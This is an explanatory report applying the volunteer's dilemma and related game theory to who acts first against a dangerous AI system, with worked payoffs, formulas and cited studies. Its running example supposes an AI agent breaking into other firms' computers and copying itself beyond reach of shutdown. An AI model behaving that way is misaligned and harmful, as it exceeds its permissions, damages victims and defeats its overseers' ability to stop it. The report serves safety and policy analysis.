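# The volunteer's dilemma in acting first against a dangerous AI system

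## When is acting first against a dangerous AI system a volunteer's dilemma?

A volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit every player, and each would rather someone else made it. Companies can face one when an AI system goes wrong. Suppose that five cloud companies each run copies of the same AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own), and that the copies have started breaking into other firms' computers. All the copies sign in with one shared password, and any of the companies can stop them all by cancelling it. The company that cancels it also cuts off customers who use the agent for ordinary work, and some of them will leave. The break-ins are costing all five companies money. Each would cancel the password if nobody else could, but since the others can, each has a reason to wait a day to see if another company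 does it.

### The game and its payoffs

The sociologist Diekmann (1985) named the situation and set out its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N players chooses separately whether to act or wait. If at least one acts, every player gains a benefit b. Each player who acts bears a cost c, which is above zero and below b, whether or not others act too. If nobody acts, everyone gets zero.

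N is the number of actors that could each end the danger alone. In the cloud example, N is 5, b is the damage each company avoids once the break-ins stop, and c is the value of the customers a company loses by acting. The thousands of firms that the agent might attack are not players unless they too can stop it alone.

If b is 10 and c is 4, the cost-benefit ratio c/b is 0.4. The payoffs for two companies are as follows, with company A's listed first in each cell.

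| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 6, 6 (b − c, b − c) | 6, 10 (b − c, b) |
| **A waits** | 10, 6 (b, b − c) | 0, 0 |

A company that acts gets 6 whatever the other does. A company that waits gets 10 if the other acts and nothing if the other also waits. So A should wait if B is going to act, and act if B is going to wait. This is why Diekmann stressed that the game has no dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do.

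The table is much like Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Stanford University's *Chicken* gives typical payoffs: 3 for driving straight while the other swerves, 2 each if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Swerving corresponds to acting. In both games each player wants to do the opposite of the other, and the worst result comes when neither swerves or acts. The games differ in the top left cell, where both players swerve or act. Two drivers who both swerve do better than one who swerves alone, because neither looks weaker than the other. Two companies that both cancel the password get 6 each, the same as one gets by acting alone, so the second company takes a loss that achieves nothing.

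*The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) treats the two-player game as equivalent to Chicken, although in Diekmann's version each player who acts bears the full cost. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) does match Chicken because it uses a version in which those who act split the cost. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, a player then gets 1 by acting alone and 1.5 if both act. Which version suits an AI case depends on the type of cost. If customers leave because a rival still offers the agent, a joint cut-off gives them nowhere to go and each company loses less, as in Chicken. Refunds and legal bills fall on each company in full even if both act, as in Diekmann's version.

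### Why the game does not say who acts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It is pure if each player simply picks an action. For the five cloud companies, the pure equilibria are the outcomes in which exactly one company acts. That company's payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if it stopped, and any of the other four would fall from 10 to 6 by joining in. If nobody acts, any company could raise its payoff from 0 to 6 by acting. If two or more act, any of them could go from 6 to 10 by dropping out.

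But there are five such equilibria, one for each company. They differ only in which company acts, and nothing in the game favours one over another. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, notes that players usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination. Even when costs are unequal, there is one such equilibrium per player as long as each values the result above its own cost of acting, as Myatt and Wallace point out in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*.

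Companies that cannot agree on a volunteer may each end up acting with some probability. In a mixed equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its own probability. With two companies, acting gives A a certain payoff of 6, and waiting gives it an expected payoff of 10 times the chance that B acts. The two are equal when that chance is 0.6. The same calculation holds for B, so each acts with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4, which is c/b. This can describe companies that don't choose at random, as long as each cannot tell what the other will decide and thinks there is a 60% chance that it will act.

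Each company then expects a payoff of 6, no more than it would get by acting for certain. Sometimes both wait and the break-ins continue, and how often this happens depends on N. Diekmann's 1985 paper counts these low payoffs among the game's defects and concludes that only a version with free communication gives a definite answer to what a rational player should do.

### Shutting down, containing and exposing

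Cancelling the password is a shutdown because it stops the system from operating. Containing a system leaves it running but takes away something it needs to do damage, such as network access. Exposing it means telling others about the danger so that they can respond. The actors who might take these steps face quite different downsides. The entries below are typical, but particular cases can differ.

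| Actor | What it can do | What that costs it | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Shut down, contain or expose | Revenue, time lost to rivals, an admission of fault | Less damage and liability from its own system |
| Cloud host | Shut down copies on its machines or cut their network access | Customers, claims for broken contracts | Machines free of the attack |
| Victim | Contain the system on its own network, or expose it | Staff time, publicity for its weak security | An end to the attack |
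| Outside evaluator | Expose | The developer's goodwill, and perhaps access to later models | Safety, and a reputation for candour |
| Employee | Expose, sometimes halt a training run | Job, shares, legal trouble | The same safety as everyone else |
| Government | Order a shutdown, block traffic, publish a warning | Economic and political damage, above all if it is mistaken | Safety for a whole country |

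The benefit b is what an actor would get even if somebody else had acted. An evaluator gains a reputation for candour only if it speaks up itself, so that gain should be subtracted from c rather than added to b. The employee's position is the least favourable in the table, since one person bears all of c and receives one person's share of the safety.

Developers can shut down a dangerous system only if they have the technical means to do so. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier AI companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. This requirement would keep developers among the players in the dilemma, but it wouldn't reduce the cost to them of a shutdown. Governments are plausible players too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise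 at RAND, a research institute, in which participants acted as a US National Security Council committee and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Whether containment is a volunteer's dilemma depends on who benefits. A victim that blocks the agent from its own network protects itself, which is ordinary self-defence. A cloud host that cuts the agent's outgoing connections protects everyone the agent might have attacked, so it has an incentive to leave the job to another host.

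Exposing a dangerous AI system works as a volunteer's act only if ignorance is the obstacle and someone would stop the system once they knew about it. Otherwise, it starts a new volunteer's dilemma among those who now know. Whoever exposes the system may also bear the losses from a shutdown. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the safety policy of the AI developer Anthropic, one reason given for the policy's 2026 revision is that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

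### Testing whether a real case fits

We can classify most cases by asking whether the actor would act if it knew nobody else would, and whether it would still act if it knew somebody else would. In a volunteer's dilemma, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

The answer to the opening question can be "no" because the cost is too high. If c rises from 4 to 14 in the cloud example while b stays at 10, cancelling the password is still worth 50 to the five companies together, but whichever company does it loses 4. No company would then act, even if it were the only one able to. Waiting is now a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each company's best choice whatever the others do, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma the players do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, whereas five companies each paying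 14 to obtain 10 would all lose. This is closer to what Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls an altruist's dilemma, where universal cooperation is worse than universal defection. If the cost is too high for only some of the companies, they drop out and the rest still face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves.

Acting first is also not a volunteer's dilemma when one actor is not enough. Suppose the copies share no password and the break-ins end only when three of the five hosts have each shut down their own copy. This is a threshold game. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) sets out the general form, in which at least k players must act and each player who acts loses c even if too few do. A company that acts alone now gets −4 and cannot stop the break-ins, so it is an equilibrium for every company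 to wait, which is never true in Diekmann's game. There are also equilibria in which exactly three act, since each of the three would lose the whole benefit by dropping out. Companies hold back in this game because they fear taking the loss and getting nothing for it. Archetti found that in groups of 20, the mixed equilibrium was worst for the group when the number of players needed was intermediate.

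An actor has no dilemma if it would act even knowing that somebody else was about to. For example, a security company that wins contracts by being seen to catch a rogue agent has a net cost below zero. Heckathorn, following the economist Mancur Olson, calls a game "privileged" when contributing leaves the contributor better off and individual and collective interests coincide. That label can easily be applied too widely. Each of the five cloud companies would give up 4 to get 10 if it were alone, but this willingness gives the others a reason to wait. Diekmann's 1993 paper lists the investment decision of two or more privileged actors among the applications of the volunteer's dilemma.

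### A firm that stops its own model while rivals continue

Whether acting first is a volunteer's dilemma depends on where the danger lies. If it comes from one particular system, stopping that system ends the danger. If only the developer can stop it, N is 1, so the developer has nobody to wait for and just weighs c against b. If hosts or victims could also stop it, they and the developer face a volunteer's dilemma.

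When the danger instead comes from a whole industry building ever more capable systems, one firm's pause leaves its rivals' models unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the firm that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a conclusion that lets it keep building such systems, and its policy concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. But the weaker claim that one firm's pause does not remove the danger is hard to dispute, and it is enough to rule out a volunteer's dilemma.

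Writers disagree about which game it is instead. The usual answer is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading laboratories, because all may be safer if all slow down, but one that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had by then signed a petition accepting that slowing down alone was too risky for any laboratory. After an open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, the philosopher Juvshik made a related argument that firms that kept working would get ahead and would also share in whatever safety the pausing firms achieved. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, also maps capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, but it maps the adoption of safe practices to the stag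 hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate provided that the other does. A firm that slows down to add safeguards is arguably both holding back in a capability race and adopting a safe practice, so its choice could fit either game.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the payoffs. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then does the same. Starting it gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to each player. Conitzer considers two extremes for when both players start it: the expected damage to each player adds up to 2r, or the second process adds no risk. His payoffs give these results.

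| Expected damage r | Risks add up | Risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma: both start and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts, whatever the other does | Stag hunt: both starting and neither starting are equilibria |

When risks are additive, the prisoner's dilemma appears only for r between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2 the race is worthwhile, and above 1 a player harms itself by joining. When risks are not additive, no value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases.

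Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar view by modeling two states, one ahead of the other, that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They find four regions, and the prisoner's dilemma occupies only part of the one where both states race. As the harm from losing control of the technology increases, the model moves to a region where each state wants to pause if the other does, or to one where each pauses regardless. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and its players are states, so it is better evidence about the structure of the problem than about what firms will do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the premise on different grounds, arguing that the prize may be smaller than advocates of racing suppose and that racing makes rivals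 more likely to race.

If a firm knew that all its rivals had stopped, it would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma but stop too in a stag hunt. The employees' petition cannot show which game the firms are in, because stopping alone is a bad move in both. Anthropic has committed to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in a stag hunt would behave this way, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise and break it. The difference matters in practice because reliable proof that the others have stopped would be enough to get a firm to stop in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma also calls for penalties on any firm that starts again.

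## Does having more possible actors make it likelier that someone acts?

In the mixed equilibrium of Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, adding possible actors makes it likelier that nobody acts. Each company able to cancel the agent's shared password does so less often when it has more others to rely on, and this outweighs the extra chances that come from having more companies. More companies would mean more safety if each acted at a constant rate. If that rate were one time in three, five companies would all fail to act 13% of the time, and ten would all fail less than 2% of the time.

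### The basic formulas

Suppose each of N companies acts with probability p. A company that acts gets b − c for certain. A company that waits gets b unless the other N − 1 companies all wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). In the mixed equilibrium acting and waiting are worth the same:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Rearranging gives the chance that all the others wait:

(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b

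So each company acts with probability

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that nobody acts, which is (1 − p)^N, comes to

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The formulas apply only when there are at least two companies. A company on its own is certain to act, because b is larger than c. If c/b is 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Companies able to act (N) | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
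| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 20% |

For any one company, the chance that all the others wait is c/b, here 20%, however many others there are. If that chance were lower, the company would always wait, and if it were higher, the company would always act. The chance that nobody acts is therefore 20% multiplied by the chance that this company waits too. As the group grows, the chance that any one company waits rises towards 1, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20%.

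The chance that nobody acts therefore never exceeds c/b. Halving the cost of acting would keep that chance below 10% for any number of companies, which is lower than it is for five companies at the original cost. The chance is higher for the five cloud companies with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10. Each acts only 20% of the time, and the break-ins continue 32% of the time. If only two of the five could cancel the password, the break-ins would continue 16% of the time.

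Even when a large group does act, it often wastes effort. With ten companies and c/b at 0.2, two or more act about half the time, although one would have been enough.

Goeree, Holt and Smith, in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, describe as surprising the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, notes that experiments typically do not find this effect, although they do find that each person volunteers less often in a larger group.

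### Possible actors and outsiders

In the mixed equilibrium, a company that could act expects a payoff of b − c regardless of N, because acting guarantees that payoff and waiting has the same expected payoff. If the benefit b is 10 and the cost c is 2, the company expects 8 whether there is one other company or ninety-nine.

Firms that the agent attacks but that cannot stop it don't bear the burden of acting. Each gets b if someone acts and nothing if nobody does, so its expected payoff is b multiplied by the chance that someone acts. If b is 10 for these firms too, each expects 10 when one company can act, 9.6 when two can, 8.7 when five can and 8.3 when ten can. The figure falls towards 8, which is what each possible actor expects regardless of how many there are. This comparison is an original calculation from Diekmann's payoffs, not a published finding.

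The difference grows large when there are many outsiders. Suppose the agent threatens a thousand outside firms with a loss of 10 each. Going from two possible actors to ten raises the firms' total expected loss from 400 to about 1,670, while each possible actor's expected payoff stays the same. Keeping the number of possible actors small therefore benefits the outside firms, which are not players in the game, but not the companies that could stop the agent.

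### When costs differ and nobody knows the others' costs

Real companies face different costs of acting. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, let costs vary and assume each player knows only its own. They prove that as the group grows, the chance of success may fall, but the expected welfare of every member, whatever its cost, stays the same or rises.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the benefit is 10 and each company's cost is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 3. In equilibrium, a company acts if its cost is below a cutoff and waits if its cost is above it. A company at the cutoff is indifferent between acting and waiting, so the cutoff equals 10 times the chance that all the others wait. With two companies, the cutoff is 2.5. Each company then has a 3/4 chance of acting and a 1/4 chance of waiting, and 10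 times 1/4 is 2.5.

| Companies able to act | Cutoff | Chance that nobody acts | A company with cost 3 expects | An outsider expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always acts | 0% | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.3% | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 11.0% | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 11.2% | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 10.8% | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Very many | close to 1 | close to 10% | close to 9 | close to 9 |

A company that acts gets 10 minus its own cost. A company that waits gets 10 minus the cutoff on average, because the cutoff equals the loss it expects from the chance that no other company acts. Every company therefore expects 10 minus its own cost or the cutoff, whichever is smaller. As more companies join, the cutoff falls, so companies with high costs gain and none lose. For example, a company with a cost of 3 always acts when it is alone. Among ten companies it never acts, and it accepts a 14%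 risk that none of the other nine will either.

People outside the group do not share these gains. The members gain by bearing less of the burden of acting, which outsiders never bore, so outsiders are left with only the lower chance of success. If a regulator asked the companies whether a wider group of possible actors had made things better, all of them could honestly say yes even though the public had become less safe.

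In this example the chance that nobody acts stops rising at about ten companies and then falls slightly. As the group grows, it approaches 1/10, which is the lowest cost any company might have divided by the benefit. If costs ranged from 0 to 4, with the same average of 2, nobody would act 7.1% of the time among ten companies and 1.6% of the time among a hundred. A large group is safe when it probably contains someone who can act at almost no cost. That is more plausible when the action is exposing a danger, since one of a hundred outside researchers may have little to lose by publishing, than when it is cancelling the password, which would lose every cloud host customers.

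### When a company doesn't know who else can act

The formulas also assume that everyone knows N. A company that finds the agent breaking into other firms' computers may not know how many others have noticed.

Suppose each of the five cloud companies has noticed with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and c/b is 0.2. A company that has noticed now acts 66% of the time, instead of 33% when all five have noticed, because some of the companies it might have relied on have not noticed. Fewer companies are in a position to act, but each of them acts more often. These effects cancel exactly, so the chance that nobody acts remains 13.4%. If the companies know how widely the news has spread, spreading it from half of them to all of them therefore does not reduce that chance. Spreading the news helps only while fewer than about a third have noticed. Below that level, every company that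 notices acts, so nobody acts only if nobody notices. If each company notices with probability 1/5, this happens 33% of the time.

Whether a company acts can also depend on whether it thinks the others know about the danger. An article in Behavioral Scientist illustrates this with a landlord who needs a tenant to change a filter and tells the tenants one at a time. A tenant who thinks nobody else knows has nobody to wait for, however many others the landlord has told. Similarly, an evaluator that warned five hosts in separate private calls might get all five to act, as long as none of them guessed that the others had been called. An email with all five addresses visible would put them back in the volunteer's dilemma. The drawback of secrecy is that all five hosts would bear the burden of acting when only one needed to.

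Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, look at uncertainty about group size itself. They replace the chance that all the others wait with an average over the possible sizes:

c/b = Σ h(n) × (1 − p)^(n−1)

where h(n) is the probability that the group has n players, including the one deciding. They prove that if the average size stays the same and the possible sizes become more spread out, each player acts at least as often as before. The reason is that the chance of being needed changes unevenly with group size. Learning that the group is smaller than expected raises it by more than learning that the group is larger lowers it, so a player who might be alone gives that possibility a lot of weight. With c/b at 0.4, players in a group of exactly three act 36% of the time by their calculation. If the group is equally likely to have one, three or five members,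 they act 58% of the time. In their experiment with 438 people, participants also volunteered more when the group size was uncertain.

When the group is known, one equilibrium is for a particular company to act while the rest wait. Hillenbrand and Winter point out that this stops working if the chosen volunteer may not be in the game. A plan that relies on one named host therefore depends on how confident the others are that the host still has the access it needs.

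A group is not always safer when each person in it is more willing to act. In Hillenbrand and Winter's example it is safer, since the formula implies that the chance of nobody acting falls from 25% to 17%. But *Bystanders* (Glazer, Hassin and Nowik, 2025) finds the reverse in a model where the number of people able to act is random and some of those who can't help still benefit. Each person acts more often than if the number were fixed, yet it is less likely that anyone acts.

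Both of their findings hold in a small example. Three companies face a c/b of 0.3. Either all three have the access needed to stop the agent or only one does, each with probability 1/2, and each company knows only whether it has access itself. A company with access should conclude that all three probably have it, since it would be three times as likely to have access in that case. It acts 74% of the time, compared with 70% if exactly two companies were known to be able to act. But 14% of the time nobody acts, up from 9%. Most of these failures occur when only one company has access and it waits for the others, which can't act.

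In Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment, participants learned nothing about the group's size from being in the game, because each session had the same number of people whatever group size the researchers drew. A company that discovers it can stop an AI system usually learns something about how many others can too, because a shared password or public warning tends to reach many companies at once. The more pessimistic result is probably the better guide in such cases.

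### When acting takes effort and may fail

Cancelling a password works every time, but exposing a hidden danger requires someone to find evidence first, and that search can fail. Ginzburg models voters who put effort into establishing a fact relevant to their vote and, if they succeed, share it through a social network. As in a volunteer's dilemma, one person's success is enough for everyone connected to them, but more effort only makes success more likely and does not guarantee it.

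In his model, people with more connections each search less. Whether more of them learn the fact depends on when searches tend to succeed, relative to the burden of searching further. If most successes come early, people who cut back give up only the least productive part of their search, so their own chance of success hardly falls and the extra searchers more than make up for it. If success usually comes after long effort, they give up the most productive part, and fewer people learn the fact.

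Applied to AI, this suggests that having more outside researchers would help expose a danger that anyone could confirm in an afternoon, such as a model that gives out private data when asked. More researchers could make it harder to expose a danger that takes months of testing to establish, because each research group would leave the long investigation to somebody else. Ginzburg's model is about voters learning about politicians, but the argument depends only on how effort turns into evidence and on everyone sharing the result.

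### When several hosts must act

If the copies of the agent do not share a password, each host may have to shut down its own. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study this threshold game with identical players. A host's shutdown now makes a difference only if it completes the required number. When three of five hosts must act, that means exactly two of the other four must be acting. There are six ways to choose those two, so the condition for a mixed equilibrium is

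6 × p² × (1 − p)² = c/b

The left side reaches its maximum of 0.375 when p is 1/2. With the original cost of 4 and benefit of 10, c/b is 0.4, so the equation has no solution. If all five hosts behave alike, the only equilibrium is for none of them to act.

When c/b is 0.2, the equation has two solutions, in which each host acts 24% or 76% of the time, and nobody acting is still an equilibrium. Nöldeke and Peña focus on the highest solution, which is best for the players and stable if they gradually adjust to one another. They prove that if the required number stays fixed, the chance of success and each player's expected payoff both fall as the group grows. Solving their equations with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2 gives these figures.

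| Hosts, of which three must act | Highest c/b at which any act | Chance that too few act | Each host expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 3.3% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 9.4% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 23.1% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 29.6% | 6.7 |
| Very many | 0.27 | 35.7% | 6.4 |

Five hosts fail less often when three volunteers are needed than when one is, 9.4% of the time against 13.4%, because each host acts far more readily when it can't leave the whole job to one other host. This advantage disappears if the hosts come to expect nobody to act, and with ten hosts it is gone even without that expectation. The last column shows that the hosts themselves do worse as their number grows, unlike in Diekmann's game, where the expected payoff does not depend on group size. They therefore have a reason of their own to want a smaller group.

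Keeping the required number of actors at three is often unrealistic for software that can spread. If any two surviving copies can continue the attack, all hosts but one must act, so each new host raises the required number by one. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) analyses this version, in which the group succeeds if no more than a fixed number of members fail to act. In one example, a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left their computers open to intrusion.

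They assume that players gradually switch to whichever choice has had the higher payoff. If the cost is low enough, one stable outcome has nearly everyone acting, and the share who act rises towards 100% as the group grows. The other stable outcome is that nobody acts, and larger groups fall into it much more easily. Suppose two hosts may hold out and c/b is 0.2. Cooperation collapses if fewer than 24% are acting initially among five hosts, or fewer than 83% among twenty. So cooperation can unravel even when most hosts have started shutting down their copies.

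### When hosts can join at different times

Hosts can watch who has already shut down a copy before deciding whether to act. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models players who can join in any period and whose costs differ and are private. In this model, when one volunteer is enough, somebody eventually acts as long as at least one player's cost is below the benefit, and the loss comes from waiting.

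This changes when success requires more than one volunteer. Each time a period passes with nobody joining, the players learn that those who have not joined have higher costs than they might have hoped. They may conclude that the group will never reach the required number, and nobody wants to bear the cost of a failed attempt. Participation can then stop for good, even though enough players would have been willing to bear their cost to secure success. Any finite group has some chance of succeeding and some chance of getting stuck.

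In very large groups, either success or failure becomes almost certain. Battaglini and Palfrey show that the outcome depends on how fast the required share of players shrinks as their number n increases. If that share falls faster than the cube root of 1/n, there are equilibria in which the group succeeds almost immediately. If it falls more slowly, every player's expected payoff goes to zero in every equilibrium. For quick success to remain possible when the number of hosts grows a thousandfold, the number that must act has to grow less than a hundredfold.

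They explain the cube root by looking at the first period. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share α of the players must act. For that many to join at once, players with costs up to about α must be willing to. But a player gains from joining only if its contribution is decisive, and the chance of that is at most about 1/√(αn). The last volunteer's cost cannot exceed its expected gain, so α can be no larger than roughly 1/√(αn). Solving for α gives a limit of roughly the cube root of 1/n. Later periods don't help a group that needs too large a share, because players would rather hold back than make a contribution that is unlikely to be decisive.

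A requirement for any fixed share of hosts to act, even 1%, is therefore hopeless once there are enough hosts, but a requirement for a fixed number, such as three, can still be met. This is more optimistic than the 36% failure rate in Nöldeke and Peña's large groups because Battaglini and Palfrey allow costs close to zero, so a huge group contains three players who can act at almost no cost. Nöldeke and Peña give every player the same cost.

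A coordinator that cannot force anyone to act cannot remove the limit. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study the best scheme in which members report their costs, the organiser recommends who should act, and everyone is willing to report honestly and follow the advice. In large groups, success again becomes certain or impossible, depending on how fast the required share falls as the group grows. Where success would fade with growth, they find that organising still brings substantial gains while the group is small. This small-group result is the more relevant one for an agent running on a few dozen cloud hosts. It offers less hope for a model whose weights anyone can download, if stopping it requires a fixed share of the people running it to switch it off.

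## How long will everyone wait?

Diekmann's game gives each company a single choice, but a company that waits today can still cancel the agent's password tomorrow. The outcome then depends on how long the companies hold out. This makes the volunteer's dilemma a war of attrition, a waiting game in which delay hurts everyone and which ends when one player gives in. According to *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), the biologist Maynard Smith first analysed such games in 1974, using the example of two animals fighting over a resource. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) applies the idea to jobs that one person can do for a whole group, such as getting up at night to quiet a crying baby. The longer one parent stays in bed, the more likely the other is to get up, but neither sleeps in the meantime.

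### The expected delay

Suppose each of N companies loses d for every day the break-ins continue, and the company that cancels the password loses c by doing so. Both figures are the same for every company, and all the companies know them. Each company acts at a rate of λ per day, so its chance of acting in any short period is λ times the length of that period.

A company that waits a little longer loses d per day. In return it saves c if one of the other N − 1 companies acts first, which happens at a rate of (N − 1)λ. In the mixed equilibrium the loss and the saving are equal:

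(N − 1) × λ × c = d

So each company acts at a rate of d/((N − 1)c), and all N together act at N times that rate. The average wait for something that happens at a constant rate is one divided by the rate, which gives

expected delay = (N − 1)c/(Nd)

*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) uses an indifference condition of the same form, but there the loss from waiting comes from discounting. A player that values the result at v and discounts the future at rate r loses r(v − c) per unit of time by delaying its net gain.

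If acting costs $100 million and each company loses $10 million a day, the results are as follows.

| Companies able to act (N) | Rate at which each acts | Expected delay | Chance that nobody has acted after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% a day | 5 days | 14% |
| 5 | 2.5% a day | 8 days | 29% |
| 10 | 1.1% a day | 9 days | 33% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 10 days | close to 37% |

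A company on its own would act at once. When it can wait for others to act, its chance of acting the next day is the same on the thirtieth day of waiting as on the first, because its situation hasn't changed.

Doubling the daily loss halves the delay, so the damage each company suffers while waiting stays the same. That damage averages $50 million per company when there are two companies and $90 million when there are ten. Adding each company's average share of the cost of acting brings either total to $100 million. A company would lose the same amount by cancelling the password on the first day, so on average the companies gain nothing by waiting.

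As in the one-shot game, outsiders do worse as the number of possible actors grows. If a thousand other firms each lose $1 million a day, their combined loss averages $5 billion when two companies can act and $9 billion when ten can. The companies don't act sooner to prevent this, because d includes only the companies' own losses.

This delay arises only if the companies have no way to settle which of them should act. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that when the game has no final date, there is also an equilibrium for each player in which that player acts immediately and the others never do. If acting stops being worthwhile after some date, generally only one of these equilibria remains, and differences between the players determine which of them acts.

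### When the chance to act can disappear

Delay is more serious if the system may become impossible to contain, for example by copying itself onto machines that don't use the shared password. Suppose containment becomes impossible at a rate of h per day, and that each company then loses L, which is larger than c. For simplicity, suppose the companies have no daily losses before then. The derivation that follows is original to this report. It assumes that action works instantly, that all the companies see it, and that they all know c, L and h.

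A company that waits still saves c if another company acts first. If the window closes first, it loses L when it could have paid c, so waiting has cost it L − c. The condition for a mixed equilibrium is now

(N − 1) × λ × c = h × (L − c)

Together the companies therefore act at a rate of

Nλ = h × (N/(N − 1)) × (L/c − 1)

When two events each happen at a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of both. The chance that the window closes before anyone acts is therefore h/(h + Nλ), which comes to

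1/(1 + (N/(N − 1)) × (L/c − 1))

The table compares this with the one-shot game when acting costs a fifth of what each company stands to lose.

| Companies able to act (N) | Chance that the window closes first | Chance that nobody acts in the one-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| Very many | close to 20% | close to 20% |

The rate h has dropped out of the formula because the companies act faster in proportion to the danger. With five companies, if the window closes at a rate of 1% a day, they act at a combined rate of 5% a day. If it closes at 10% a day, waiting is ten times as risky and they act at 50% a day, so the odds of acting in time stay the same.

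The companies fail more often when they can watch one another. In both games each company expects to lose c in total, since it could always pay c at the start. With two companies in the one-shot game, each pays 80% of the time, and often both do. These payments make up most of the expected loss, so little of it comes from failure. When the companies can see each other act, at most one pays. This avoids duplicate payments, but the companies also become more willing to wait, and the added losses from failure cancel the saving.

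The result depends heavily on L, which again covers only the companies' own losses. Suppose the agent's escape would do enormous damage to the public, but any one of five companies could stop it for $100 million, and each would lose only $150 million if it escaped. The window then closes before any of them acts 62% of the time. If each stood to lose $2 billion, perhaps because courts would hold it liable, the figure would be 4%.

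Putting the daily loss d back makes h matter again. Waiting now costs d + h(L − c) per day, and the chance that the window closes first becomes

1/(1 + (N/(N − 1)) × (L/c − 1 + d/(hc)))

Suppose there are five companies, acting costs $100 million, the final loss is $500 million and each day of waiting loses $10 million. The chance that the window closes before anyone acts is 5.4% if it closes at a rate of 1% a day and 13.8% at 10% a day, and it approaches 16.7% as that rate rises. Daily losses reduce this chance most when the danger is slow, because they have more time to push someone into acting.

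### When companies misjudge the danger or act slowly

Companies can hurry in proportion to the danger only if they know how large it is. If all five believe that h is a tenth of its true value, they act at a tenth of the rate they should. When L is five times c and there are no daily losses, the window then closes before anyone acts 67% of the time instead of 17%. If they overestimate h tenfold, this happens 2% of the time.

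The assumption that everyone can see when someone acts fails most clearly for private warnings. An evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw cannot tell whether another evaluator has already reported it to the developer in confidence. The longer it waits, the more confident it may become that another evaluator has reported the flaw, and the less reason it has to report it too.

For AI systems, though, the assumption that action is instant is probably the most damaging. A company may need days to discover that an AI agent is behind a series of break-ins. Shutting the agent down may then require finding copies on many machines while the remaining copies keep running. The detection and shutdown delays work differently, so calculating them separately is useful.

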